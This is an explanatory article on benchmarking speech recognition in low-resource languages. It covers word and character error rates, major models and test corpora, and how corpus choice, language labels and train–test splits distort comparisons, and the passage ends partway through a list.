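# Evaluating speech recognition across many low-resource languages

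## Error rates, models and test corpora

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into written text. It works well enough for dictation, captions and voice assistants in English and a few dozen other languages. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no ASR system, and for many that do, there is little evidence of how well it works. Researchers gather this evidence with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of recordings paired with human-made transcripts. Anyone can run a model on the recordings and count its mistakes.

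Evaluating speech recognition in one language is fairly simple. A benchmark that spans dozens of languages has to use whatever recordings exist, so one language may come from telephone calls and the next from Bible readings, and the models being tested were also trained on different languages. How the models rank therefore depends partly on the benchmark builders' decisions, from which recordings they choose to how they average the scores. All of these decisions affect the ranking through the error rate, which is a simple calculation.

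### Counting errors

The model receives a recording and produces a text, the hypothesis. A scoring program compares it with the human transcript, the reference, and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). If S, D and I are those counts and N is the number of words in the reference, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

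Suppose the reference is "the boat leaves the harbour at six" and the model writes "the boat leave harbour at about six". The two texts line up like this:

| Reference | the | boat | leaves | the | harbour | at | – | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | the | boat | leave | – | harbour | at | about | six |
| Error | | | S | D | | | I | |

That makes one error of each kind against seven reference words, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%.

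Both sentences have seven words, and a program that simply compared them position by position would find four mismatches, because the missing "the" shifts the words after it. Scoring programs therefore search for the alignment with the fewest errors. They fill in a grid where E(i, j) is the smallest number of errors between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the hypothesis:

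E(i, j) = min[ E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if word i of the reference matches word j of the hypothesis, and 1 otherwise. A step from E(i−1, j) is a deletion, a step from E(i, j−1) is an insertion, and a diagonal step is a match or a substitution. The edges of the grid are E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j, and the last cell gives S + D + I for the whole sentence.

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) shows how three models, none of them trained on German, transcribed the German sentence "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). One model wrote "vas comt als nekstes". Three of the four words are wrong, so the WER is 75%. "Was" needs one character edit, "kommt" needs two and "nächstes" needs three, which makes six errors in 22 characters, including spaces, and a CER of 27%.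 Without spaces, the CER is 32%. Another model wrote "vas komt als nekstes", which has the same WER and a CER of 23%, counting spaces. The third model, which had been given a few German recordings with their transcripts as examples just beforehand, got the sentence right.

Which of the two rates suits which language is much debated, but they share some limits. Writing "leave" for "leaves" counts as much as dropping "not" from a medical instruction. The calculation also doesn't check the reference transcript for errors, which matters in languages without a settled spelling. When Keren and colleagues commissioned new transcripts for their corpus, inconsistent spelling was among the most frequent problems their reviewers found.

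### Why rates exceed 100%

Each reference word can contribute at most one substitution or deletion, so S + D never exceeds N, but the number of insertions has no upper limit. If a model transcribes the earlier four-word German sentence as 20 words, all wrong, the best alignment has 4 substitutions and 16 insertions, and the WER is (4 + 0 + 16) / 4 = 500%. A model that returned an empty line would have 4 deletions and a WER of 100%. Most users would probably also prefer the empty line, though perhaps not by as large a margin.

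Error rates above 100% are common. In a comparison of models on Ghanaian languages, *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) reports a WER of 344% for Google's Gemma 3n on 50 Bible recordings in Dagbani. *Voice of a Continent* (Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,181% for OpenAI's Whisper on Akuapem Twi, which Whisper does not support. Rates can be this high on supported languages too. Keren and colleagues ran the small version of Whisper on 76 Common Voice languages that Whisper covers, and its average CER on the test recordings was 111.7%.

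A word error rate (WER) above 100% is usually caused by hallucination, meaning text that corresponds to nothing in the recording. Many recognisers produce text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, so they can fall into a loop or continue after the speaker has stopped. *Where Are We at with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* reports that several well-known multilingual models exceeded 100% WER on Bambara, a language of Mali, and attributes this to severe hallucinations.

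Insertions count towards the errors but not towards N, so an error rate is not an ordinary percentage, and subtracting it from 100 does not give an accuracy. Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models on African languages, explains CER as the percentage of characters incorrectly transcribed. That is a fair description when rates are low, but it stops making sense when a model inserts many characters. Some benchmark papers print the rates as fractions, so 0.34 means 34% and 1.23 means 123%.

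### The models

OpenAI's Whisper is one of the most widely used speech models. An encoder turns the audio into a numerical representation, and a decoder uses it to write the text piece by piece. *WaxalNet* (2026), a benchmark of spontaneous African speech, reports that Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts of uneven quality, which is the figure for the original release. The model card for OpenAI's *whisper large v3* gives 1 million hours of such audio plus 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version of Whisper. Whisper covers 99 languages, of which Elmadany and colleagues count only nine as African. The user can specify the language with a code or let Whisper identify it.

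Meta's **MMS** (Massively Multilingual Speech) covers far more languages. Meta trained the encoder on around 500,000 hours of untranscribed speech. A simple output layer assigns characters directly to short slices of audio, a method known as connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model card for *mms 1b all* lists 1,162 languages. Each has its own adapter, a small set of additional weights, and the user has to give a language code, such as "fra" for French, to load the right one.

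**SeamlessM4T**, also from Meta, is mainly a translation system for speech and text. Its second version recognises speech in about 100 languages, according to WaxalNet. It needs a code for the output language, which for transcription is the language of the recording.

**Omnilingual ASR**, Meta's successor to MMS, covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier ASR system had supported. The models have from 300 million to 7 billion parameters and come in two main designs, a CTC version and a version with a decoder, which Keren and colleagues call LLM-ASR. That name is slightly misleading. They chose it because the decoder has the same architecture as a large language model (LLM), the kind of network that generates text in chatbots. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library* (2025) lists the language code as an option for the LLM versions only. The language code also specifies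 the script, as in "cmn_Hans" for Mandarin in simplified characters. This helps with languages like Urdu that people write in more than one script. Keren and colleagues report that the CTC models often fail by writing in the wrong script. They sometimes left the code out at random when training the LLM versions, so these models work with or without it. A separate variant handles languages absent from its training by using a few transcribed recordings as examples, as it did to transcribe the German sentence above correctly.

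**Speech models built on large language models** attach a speech encoder to an LLM, and the user requests a transcript with a written instruction. Examples are Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and IBM's Granite Speech. Some models of this type transcribe only English, while the multilingual predecessor of Alibaba's newest recogniser supported 31 languages. The newest recogniser, described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), accepts a list of expected languages in the instruction, such as Chinese and French. *LoASR-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models of this type on low-resource languages from a range of families and found clear limitations.

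### The recordings

A corpus is a collection of recordings with transcripts. The test recordings in one language from one corpus form a dataset-language pair, the smallest unit for which a benchmark reports a score. The same few corpora supply most of these pairs.

| Corpus | Speech style | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | Read sentences | Google; translations of a common pool of sentences, in 102 languages |
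| Common Voice | Read sentences | Volunteers, organised by Mozilla; 289 languages in version 24.0 |
| MLS (Multilingual LibriSpeech) | Read books | Public audiobooks in 8 European languages |
| MMS-Lab | Read scripture | New Testament recordings that Meta gathered in more than 1,100 languages |
| NCHLT | Prompted speech, broadband recording | South Africa's 11 official languages at the time, about 200 speakers each |
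| Lwazi | Prompted speech over the telephone | The same 11 languages, about 200 speakers each |
| NaijaVoices | Read, or conversational (sources disagree) | Nigerian community project; about 600 hours each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba |

Nearly all of this speech is read aloud, which makes it easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that current systems struggled with recent YouTube recordings even where they did well on Common Voice and FLEURS. Mozilla has begun building a separate corpus of spontaneous speech, and the first version, released in September 2025, covered 58 languages.

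Labels for speech type are not always consistent. Elmadany and colleagues mark NaijaVoices as read speech, while Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, mark it as conversational. The difference matters because NaijaVoices supplies 29% of all the test recordings in PazaBench. Elmadany and colleagues are also inconsistent about Lwazi. Their overview table lists it as telephone conversations, but their appendix describes speakers who each read about 30 prompts over the telephone. The appendix is more detailed and more likely to be correct.

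Recording conditions can matter as much as style. NCHLT and Lwazi cover the same languages with similar numbers of speakers, but Elmadany and colleagues found that MMS had a WER of 31% on Zulu in NCHLT and 70% on Zulu in Lwazi. MMS-Lab is among the easier corpora, with clean recordings and only a handful of speakers per language. Keren and colleagues warn against comparing error rates on it directly with those from more varied corpora.

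A corpus name may also cover several sets of recordings. Common Voice, for example, grows with every release. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) put version 24.0 at 38,932 hours, about two thirds of which volunteers had validated. Version 26.0 followed in 2026 with four more languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* for the scripted corpus. Elmadany and colleagues used version 19, Keren and colleagues version 22, and Muchai and colleagues version 23, so a model's Common Voice score means little without the version number.

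### What counts as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little transcribed speech to train on. How little is up to whoever writes the paper. Keren and colleagues sort languages by the hours of transcribed speech in their own training data:

| Band | Hours of training data | Languages | Average CER, largest LLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 10 | 546 | 18.0% |
| Mid | 10 to 50 | 881 | not shown here |
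| High | over 50 | 249 | 3.1% |

The average also stayed below 5% in the middle band. Performance still differed between bands, as the same model had a CER below 10% in 95% of the high-resource languages but only 36% of the low-resource ones.

The bands are still based on one training corpus, and hours are a crude measure. According to the news site The Decoder, the New Testament recordings behind MMS-Lab average 32 hours per language, so a language can reach the middle band on scripture alone. NaijaVoices by itself has enough hours to put Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba far into the top band, although many papers would call all three low-resource.

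Other authors use a different threshold for "low-resource", or none. GigaSpeechBench classifies Japanese, Korean and Indonesian as low-resource. Muchai and colleagues call Swahili and Arabic mid-resource without giving a threshold. Elmadany and colleagues cite an older scheme by Joshi and colleagues, which sorts languages into six classes by available resources, from "The Left-Behinds" to "The Winners". Languages with more speakers do not always have more public audio. Elmadany and colleagues found 0.21 hours for Nigerian Pidgin, which has roughly 120 million speakers, and 307 hours for Swati, which has 4.7 million. A claim that a model does well on low-resource languages therefore needs a list of the languages, or at least a threshold in hours.

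### Three benchmarks

SimbaBench, which Elmadany and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers 61 African languages across speech recognition, speech synthesis and language identification. UBC NLP's *SimbaBench Leaderboard* still gives that figure. For speech recognition alone, the paper reports results on 56 test sets in 46 languages.

*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that tests models on 149 languages and another 93 accents and dialects, with about ten minutes of test audio for each. Entrants upload their model to a server, which runs it on hidden recordings and scores both the transcript, by CER, and the predicted language.

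Microsoft Research in Nairobi started PazaBench in 2026 with 52 models and 39 African languages. The languages came from six corpora, which yield 60 dataset-language pairs. By August 2026 the live leaderboard had grown to 53 models and 61 languages, so scores from the paper and the website may be averages over different languages.

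## Choosing test sets and matching them across languages

Few corpora contain every language that a benchmark builder wants to test, so most builders take different languages from different corpora. This does fairly little harm to comparisons between models, since the models transcribe the same recordings, but comparisons between languages are much riskier. If a model makes more mistakes in one language than in another, the first language may be harder for it, or the recordings in that language may be worse. Language and recording quality change together, so the scores can't show which one caused the difference, a problem statisticians call confounding.

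### Zulu and Xhosa on two corpora

Meta's MMS did much worse on Zulu in the telephone corpus Lwazi than in the broadband corpus NCHLT. Elmadany and colleagues also tested it on other South African languages in both corpora, and the gap doesn't always run in that direction. These are the word error rates for four of the languages:

| Language | Lwazi (telephone) | NCHLT (broadband) | Lwazi minus NCHLT |
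|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 70.12% | 31.31% | 38.81 |
| Xhosa | 73.89% | 35.24% | 38.65 |
| Venda | 71.16% | 85.98% | −14.82 |
| Afrikaans | 92.06% | 118.72% | −26.66 |

In both corpora, MMS's WER is just under four points lower on Zulu than on Xhosa. But a benchmark builder who could only get Lwazi for Zulu and NCHLT for Xhosa would report WERs of 70.12% for Zulu and 35.24% for Xhosa, which would make Zulu look twice as hard. Swapping the corpora would make Xhosa look more than twice as hard. The distortion is larger in CER, where MMS scores 32.66% on Zulu in Lwazi and 5.76% on Xhosa in NCHLT, a ratio of 5.7.

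A builder can't reliably adjust scores from one corpus to another by measuring the gap on a language that appears in both and applying it to other languages. The adjustment works well for Xhosa, because MMS does worse on Lwazi than on NCHLT by almost the same number of points in Zulu and in Xhosa. Xhosa's NCHLT score plus Zulu's gap is 35.24 + 38.81 = 74.05%, and its real Lwazi score is 73.89%. But the same calculation gives 157.53% for Afrikaans, whose real score is 92.06%, and 124.79% for Venda, whose real score is 71.16%. It probably works for Zulu and Xhosa because they are closely related. A builder also can't check the adjustment on the languages that need it, because checking requires scores on both corpora, and a language with both doesn't need adjusting.

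Testing languages on mismatched corpora can create a difference between them, and testing them on a difficult corpus can hide a real difference. MMS supports Zulu for speech recognition but not Venda, yet the two languages are only about a point apart on Lwazi, compared with 55 points on NCHLT. Someone who tested MMS only on Lwazi might conclude that language support hardly matters.

The choice of test set can also change which model ranks higher. On Afrikaans, MMS has a lower error rate than OpenAI's Whisper in Common Voice (26.29% against 35.85%) but a higher one in Lwazi (92.06% against 66.05%) and NCHLT (118.72% against 77.61%). Even within a single language, which corpus is harder can depend on the model. On Zulu, Whisper did far worse in NCHLT (648%) than in Lwazi (165%), while MMS did worse in Lwazi.

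Elmadany and colleagues attribute the gap on Zulu and Xhosa to data quality. Telephone recording is a plausible part of the explanation, since a telephone line removes the higher frequencies of speech. They also point out that NCHLT has over 50 hours per language and Lwazi only 4 to 10, which makes NCHLT better training material. That would matter for a model trained on these corpora, but they tested MMS as Meta had released it. Before testing, they converted all recordings to the same audio format, as many test-set builders do. This makes the files easier to handle but doesn't restore the frequencies lost over the telephone.

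### The same problem in published results

López, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages*, tested eleven systems on seven languages, using one corpus per language. The Basque, Catalan and Galician recordings are of volunteers reading prompts, the Portuguese are audiobooks, the Spanish and Turkish are media clips from YouTube, and the German are from Common Voice. Spanish had higher error rates than German, although developers have plenty of Spanish to train on. López and colleagues attribute this to the recordings and acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of a language from that of its corpus.

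The comparison of Basque with Catalan and Galician is one of the sounder ones in the study, because all three sets of recordings belong to one family of corpora, with the same kind of prompts and 29 to 36 speakers each. Basque was the hardest language for most systems, and the corpus probably explains little of its difference from Catalan and Galician. The benchmark includes Turkish and German as controls, to show the effect of having fewer or more resources, but they come from different corpora, so that comparison has the same weakness as the one between Spanish and German.

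*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six languages in what its authors call a controlled study. The data for five languages come from one Kenyan corpus, but the data for Swahili, the only language they class as mid-resource, come from Common Voice. If a model does better on Swahili than on the others, the reason could be that Swahili has more training data or that its test set comes from a different corpus.

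A benchmark with several corpora for one language can at least measure how much the corpus matters. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a collection of 142 languages from 15 corpora and found the widest gap between corpora in Urdu. Its best model, a further-trained version of MMS, had a CER of 21.8% on Urdu from Common Voice and 56.9% on Urdu from FLEURS. The model averaged 15.5% over the main group of languages, so Urdu looks either moderately difficult or close to a failure, depending on the corpus.

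Shi and colleagues don't explain the gap. Lack of training on FLEURS is an unlikely cause, because their training data included an hour from each dataset-language pair. Urdu also had the widest gap with many of the other models and settings they tried, so the gap isn't specific to one model.

### From reading aloud to YouTube

A benchmark that uses FLEURS or Common Voice for every language avoids some of the confounding, but read sentences give little evidence about how people ordinarily talk. *GigaSpeechBench* has about 20 hours of recent YouTube speech for each of 14 languages and regional varieties, and its authors also ran many of the same systems on the two read corpora. These are the word error rates of six systems on Thai:

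| System | FLEURS | Common Voice | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 5.88% | 5.00% | 48.78% |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 6.29% | 1.50% | 13.90% |
| Omnilingual ASR, 3B LLM version (Meta) | 8.56% | 5.04% | 30.72% |
| Whisper large v3 (OpenAI) | 8.62% | 6.84% | 27.02% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 8.66% | 4.45% | 15.66% |
| Chirp 3 (Google) | 10.38% | 5.52% | 17.52% |

GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rate of any system on the FLEURS recordings but the highest of the 14 systems tested on Thai from YouTube. Chirp 3 had the highest FLEURS error rate in this table, but on YouTube it made just over a third as many errors as GPT-4o Transcribe. The FLEURS scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a system to caption Thai videos.

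The rise also varies a lot between languages. Scribe v2's error rate went from 2.71% on FLEURS to 10.52% on YouTube for Vietnamese, and from 3.92% to 38.52% for Malay, although the two languages look about equally easy for it on FLEURS.

It's hard to say how much of the rise comes from conversation itself, because the YouTube recordings also have background noise, distant microphones and some overlapping speakers. The authors preferred videos from the past year, which developers are less likely to have used for training, so part of the gap may exist because the models had already seen the older corpora. Separating these causes matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why Malay is harder than Vietnamese, but it hardly matters to someone choosing a system, since the system will have to transcribe new recordings of real conversation.

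### Reconciling labels and writing systems

Anyone merging corpora first has to make sure that a language label means the same thing in each one. Chen and colleagues found that it often didn't when they assembled the 149 languages of the ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge from earlier versions of the benchmark. Many of the conflicts were about how the languages were written.

Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Some corpora don't indicate which one their transcripts use, and neither standard corresponds clearly to particular spoken dialects, so a model can't reliably infer the expected spelling from the audio. Chen and colleagues removed all Norwegian data. Shi and colleagues had already dropped the Norwegian part of one corpus because of mismatched annotations, along with recordings of Highland Puebla Nahuatl, a language of Mexico.

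Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, measured how much the Norwegian problem can cost. They took a model trained on Bokmål and tested it on the Norwegian recordings in FLEURS, which carry a Bokmål label, and in Common Voice, which carry a Nynorsk label:

| Norwegian test set | WER | Deletions | Insertions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
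| FLEURS (Bokmål label) | 23.8% | 11.1% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Common Voice (Nynorsk label) | 49.1% | 11.8% | 1.6% | 35.0% |

The model dropped and added words at similar rates in both corpora, so almost the whole difference is in substitutions. Lau and colleagues read through these and found that most were Bokmål spellings of words that the reference had in Nynorsk, such as "jeg" for "eg" ("I"). From the two totals alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that the Common Voice recordings were much noisier or that the model couldn't cope with another dialect. The labels are also only roughly right, since about 9% of the FLEURS sentences are in Nynorsk and 8% of the Common Voice sentences are in Bokmål.

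Serbian has two alphabets. Chen and colleagues found Latin transcripts in FLEURS and Cyrillic ones in Common Voice, so a model that always writes Cyrillic would get nearly every word wrong on FLEURS unless the builder converts the text before scoring. Lau and colleagues point out that neither corpus includes the script in its language codes, and that a language's usual script can change. Kazakhstan, for instance, is moving from Cyrillic to Latin.

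Chen and colleagues regard Tagalog and Filipino as technically distinct languages, but merged them because the corpora don't reliably distinguish between them.

The remaining conflicts came from the language codes. The international standard ISO 639-3 gives each language a three-letter code, and it also gives codes to some groups of related varieties, called macro-languages. Malay recordings carry the macro-language code "msa" in some corpora and the specific code "zlm" in others. Odia, a language of eastern India, appears as both "ori" and "ory". A program that treats each code as a separate language will count Malay twice in an average over languages. In the Challenge's language identification scores, a model could also lose points for predicting "msa" when the file is labeled "zlm".

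Removing a language, as with Norwegian, keeps the scores reliable, but people who need that language can't use the benchmark to evaluate it. Merging keeps the recordings but loses a distinction that speakers may care about. Either choice seems defensible as long as the builder reports it.

### What audits found in FLEURS and Common Voice

The Norwegian test was part of a larger audit in which Lau and colleagues at Google examined Common Voice 17, FLEURS and VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speeches. They computed measures such as sentence length and the share of each recording that contains speech. They also asked native speakers of about 40 languages to review 100 random sentences from each language's part of a corpus.

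Some of the faults were in the recordings. In 35 Common Voice languages, the median recording lasted under four seconds, because many prompts were short phrases or single words. In FLEURS, the medians ranged from 9 to 24 seconds. Common Voice had 21 hours of audio for Taiwanese Southern Min, but less than half of it was speech. The Danish part of FLEURS was also less than half speech, mainly because people sat too far from the microphone. The Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole recordings in Common Voice 17 each came from a single speaker, so a Zulu score from that release would measure how well a model transcribes one person's speech.

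Other faults were in the choice of text. FLEURS labels its Arabic as Egyptian, but 98.6% of the sentences were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and none were in dialect. About 90% of the sentences labeled Cantonese were in Standard Written Chinese, which is largely based on Mandarin, and none were in written Cantonese. The Fula recordings cover only the dialect of Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers.

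The Arabic finding affects how to read *GigaSpeechBench*, which compares results on FLEURS and YouTube for Egypt. Whisper had a word error rate of 10.96% on FLEURS, the second best of the 12 systems with scores on both, and 69.78% on YouTube, which put it tenth. A gap like this in Thai would mostly come from recording conditions and speaking style, but for Egypt the language variety probably changed too, from formal Arabic to everyday Egyptian.

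Lau and colleagues found that data quality was better in languages with more institutional support, such as official status and an established written standard. VoxPopuli, which covers mostly languages of this kind, had no script or dialect problems. This is a problem for low-resource benchmarks because the languages with the fewest corpora also tend to have the least reliable ones, and a benchmark builder with only one corpus for a language has nothing to compare it with.

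FLEURS took its sentences from the translation dataset FLORES. For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), native speakers reviewed and corrected the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and Zulu text in FLORES. The paper also lists complaints from other users, including Mandarin text in place of Cantonese, which fits what Lau and colleagues found in FLEURS. Translation errors matter less for speech recognition than for translation, because the transcript is still correct if a speaker reads a clumsy sentence exactly as written. But if the speaker corrects a mistake while reading, the reference contains a word that nobody said.

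### Three ways to assemble a benchmark

FLEURS, a parallel corpus, comes closest to a controlled experiment. Professional translators put the same English Wikipedia sentences into 101 other languages, and three native speakers recorded each sentence, so the content and style of speech are roughly the same in every language. The recordings still vary in quality, as the Danish ones show, and the label problems remain. The sentences are formal and encyclopaedic, and there are less than three hours of test audio per language. For low-resource work, the biggest limitation is that FLEURS covers only 20 of the 39 African languages in PazaBench.

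**A union of public corpora.** Muchai and colleagues took this route for PazaBench. They looked for corpora that included underrepresented African languages and had validated transcripts, compatible licences, standardised metadata and separate test data. Six made it into the benchmark:

| Corpus | Languages | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 23.0 | 23 | 78,546 |
| NaijaVoices | 3 | 57,529 |
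| African Next Voices, Kenya | 5 | 24,508 |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | 6 | 21,692 |
| FLEURS | 20 | 12,813 |
| ALFFA (broadcast and read speech) | 3 | 4,350 |

They didn't apply the last criterion strictly, since NaijaVoices had no test set and they had to sample one themselves. All the criteria concern whether a corpus is usable by itself. None requires the corpora to share languages, which a comparison between languages needs. The table lists 60 dataset-language pairs for 39 languages, so at most 21 languages can appear in more than one corpus, and at least 18 appear in only one. For those languages, we can't tell whether a result reflects the language or the recordings.

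This weakens some of the paper's conclusions about languages. Muchai and colleagues found the lowest median CERs on Lingala, Luganda and Nyungwe and very high ones on Arabic, Amharic and Tamazight. They conclude that a difficult script can matter more than the amount of training data. They may well be right, but the recordings also differ, so a better test would compare only languages from the same corpus, such as the 20 in FLEURS.

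SimbaBench, the benchmark by Elmadany and colleagues, combines a broader range of public corpora and sets few other conditions for including them. In its full table of speech recognition results, only 12 languages have more than one test set. Ten of these are South African languages that appear in both Lwazi and NCHLT. Elmadany and colleagues score each corpus separately, which makes the Zulu and Xhosa comparison possible.

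Builders who collect new recordings can choose the speech style, the amount per language and the transcription rules. *GigaSpeechBench* searched for YouTube channels in each language and selected videos with spontaneous conversation. It excluded recordings that were largely unintelligible, and also videos longer than an hour, so that a few speakers wouldn't dominate. A professional company then segmented and transcribed the audio, and reported an accuracy above 98%. This is expensive, which is presumably why the low-resource part covers only 14 languages and varieties, while Common Voice covers hundreds. The method also favours languages with plenty of openly licensed video, and many low-resource languages have very little.

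New recordings can also have faulty transcripts. When Keren and colleagues commissioned speech for Omnilingual ASR, technicians found the wrong writing system in 10.5% of the transcript files. Because they had commissioned the work, they could have it redone or exclude the files.

Collecting recordings by the same procedure also does not make them equally difficult. In GigaSpeechBench, the lowest word error rate of any system was 13.76% for Syrian speech and 51.34% for Moroccan speech. Moroccan Arabic may be much harder for current systems, or the Moroccan videos may have been noisier. Finding out would require recordings of Syrian and Moroccan speakers in similar conditions.

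Combining test sets from several corpora is usually the only practical way to compare models across as many languages as possible. Comparisons between languages should then use only recordings from a corpus those languages share. A small amount of new conversational speech, even in a few languages, also helps check whether the ranking of models holds outside read sentences.

### How the choice of languages changes the ranking

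Meta's Omnilingual ASR models lead PazaBench by a wide margin. The best has a median CER of 9%, against 81% for Whisper large v3. On English the picture is very different. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, describe a public ranking with one track for English and another for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. On 27 March 2026 it had 86 systems, and the best Omnilingual model stood 53rd on English. Several models appear in both benchmarks, with these word error rates:

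| Model | English | Five other European languages | PazaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft) | 6.02% | 4.41% | 123% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 (Nvidia) | 6.32% | 4.81% | 97% |
| Canary 1B v2 (Nvidia) | 7.15% | 4.60% | 129% |
| Whisper large v3 (OpenAI) | 7.44% | 4.81% | 98% |
| Omnilingual ASR, 7B LLM version (Meta) | 8.14% | 4.39% | 34% |

The two European columns use version 2 of the Omnilingual model, but PazaBench's list has no version number for it. The version probably makes little difference, since the earlier one scored 4.68% on the five European languages.

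Omnilingual ASR ranks last of these models on English and first on the other two sets. Its 53rd place on English exaggerates its weakness, because many good English systems have similar scores and the leader is at 5.42%. The gaps on PazaBench are much larger. Omnilingual ASR covers most of the African languages and the other four models cover few or none, so PazaBench largely measures which languages the developers included. This is useful to someone who needs a recogniser for Luganda, but it gives almost no information about which model is better at a language that all five support.

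Adding a few languages can have the same effect within Europe. Whisper and Parakeet both average 4.81% on the five European languages. The benchmark by López and colleagues keeps German, Spanish and Portuguese but adds Basque, Catalan, Galician and Turkish. On that benchmark, Whisper averages 19.34% and Parakeet 51.85%. Parakeet doesn't cover Basque, and its output for that language was close to random.

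The leaderboard also confounds language with type of speech. All five models in the table have higher error rates on English than on the other European languages, although English has more training data than any of them. Srivastav and colleagues list only read speech for the five-language track, while the English track includes meetings and earnings calls.

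## Dividing recordings into training and test data

After choosing the corpora, a benchmark builder has to decide which recordings to use for testing and which to leave for training. No recording should be in both parts, because a model may partly memorize its training data. Most corpora also have a third part, the development data, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

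Putting separate recordings in the training and test sets isn't enough, because recordings in the two sets can still share a speaker, a sentence or a recording session. Which of these overlaps to prevent depends on what the builder wants the test score to measure.

### Four conventions

Many corpora come with an official split, and Elmadany and colleagues use it in SimbaBench wherever one exists. The main reason to use an official split is that scores are comparable when everyone tests on the same recordings. Developers also know which recordings to leave out of training.

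A speaker-disjoint split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. Most recognisers have to work for people who weren't in the training data, so testing them on speakers who were could overstate their accuracy.

A random split assigns each recording to the training or test data by chance, so both have the same mix of voices and recording conditions. It also works for corpora without speaker labels.

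Some benchmarks also take a fixed amount of audio per language, so that large corpora don't dominate. The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge, for example, tests on about ten minutes per language. Elmadany and colleagues sampled five hours per language to train their own models, plus 30 minutes of development data. A quota like this leaves most of a large corpus unused, and a small corpus may not have enough audio to fill it. Elmadany and colleagues report a training total of 215 hours for 43 languages, exactly five hours each, but their whole collection has only 0.32 hours of Dyula.

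### Common Voice and FLEURS

In Common Voice, many volunteers read the same sentences. Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 6.58 recordings per sentence in its Persian data for *Neyshekar*, their paper on a newer Persian corpus. Mozilla's official splits keep each contributor's recordings in one part and, by default, include only one recording of each sentence. A model trained on the official training data is therefore tested on new speakers and new sentences.

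This guarantee leaves much of the data unused. In Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, the Dagbani splits include only 4,539 of the 13,596 validated recordings, divided almost equally between training, development and test data. Adding the other two thirds to the training data could introduce other readings of the test sentences and other recordings of the test speakers. The guarantee also applies only to contributor identifiers, and one person can have several, so the same speaker could still appear in both training and test data.

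Official test splits can be very small. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* has 21 test recordings for Twi, or about a minute and a half of speech if they are of average length for the corpus. An error rate measured on so few recordings has a very wide margin of error.

FLEURS assigns each sentence to the training, development or test set, so different people's recordings of the same sentence stay together. The training speakers don't appear in the development or test sets. Those two sets can share speakers, but this matters less because developers don't train on either.

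### When there is no official split

For corpora without an official split, Elmadany and colleagues put 90% of the data in the training set and 10% in the test set. They don't mention preventing the same speakers or sentences from appearing in both.

Muchai and colleagues had to make their own test set for NaijaVoices. They merged the corpus's batches, stratified the data and sampled 3% of it. Stratifying means dividing data into groups, such as languages or age bands, and sampling from each so that none is missing by chance. Muchai and colleagues don't say which groups they used, or whether the test speakers also appear in the other 97%. Speaker overlap wouldn't matter for a model that never trained on NaijaVoices, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on the remaining recordings would probably test it on voices that were also in its training data.

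Scores are hard to compare when each team makes its own split. Suppose two teams each make a random 90–10 split of a corpus with 26,000 recordings. Each test set has 2,600 recordings, but on average the two sets share only 260. If the second team tests the first team's model, about 90% of the test recordings will have been in that model's training data. Both papers would report a random 90–10 split, so a reader couldn't detect the problem.

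Publishing a list of the files in each part solves this. For *MGhana-ST*, a speech translation dataset for Ghanaian languages, Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues (2026) list every segment's audio file, start time and end time. They also fixed the random seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable, but a seed reproduces a split only if the input is identical. Their copy lacked the audio for 39.9% of the annotated Ewe segments, so someone with the complete audio could use the same seed and get different test data. Elmadany and colleagues release their test sets as configuration files, which should make the SimbaBench splits reusable even where they made the 90–10 split themselves.

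### How much the choice of speaker matters

*Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux, 2022) argues that speaker-disjoint splits can be misleading when a corpus has few speakers. It uses data from Fongbe, Wolof, Swahili, Iban and an endangered North American language it calls Language H. The Language H recordings are all of one elder and form two datasets, one with carefully verified transcripts and one with rougher ones.

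They compared ten ways of splitting the data:

- For Fongbe, Wolof and Iban, they held out one speaker at a time for testing and trained on the others.
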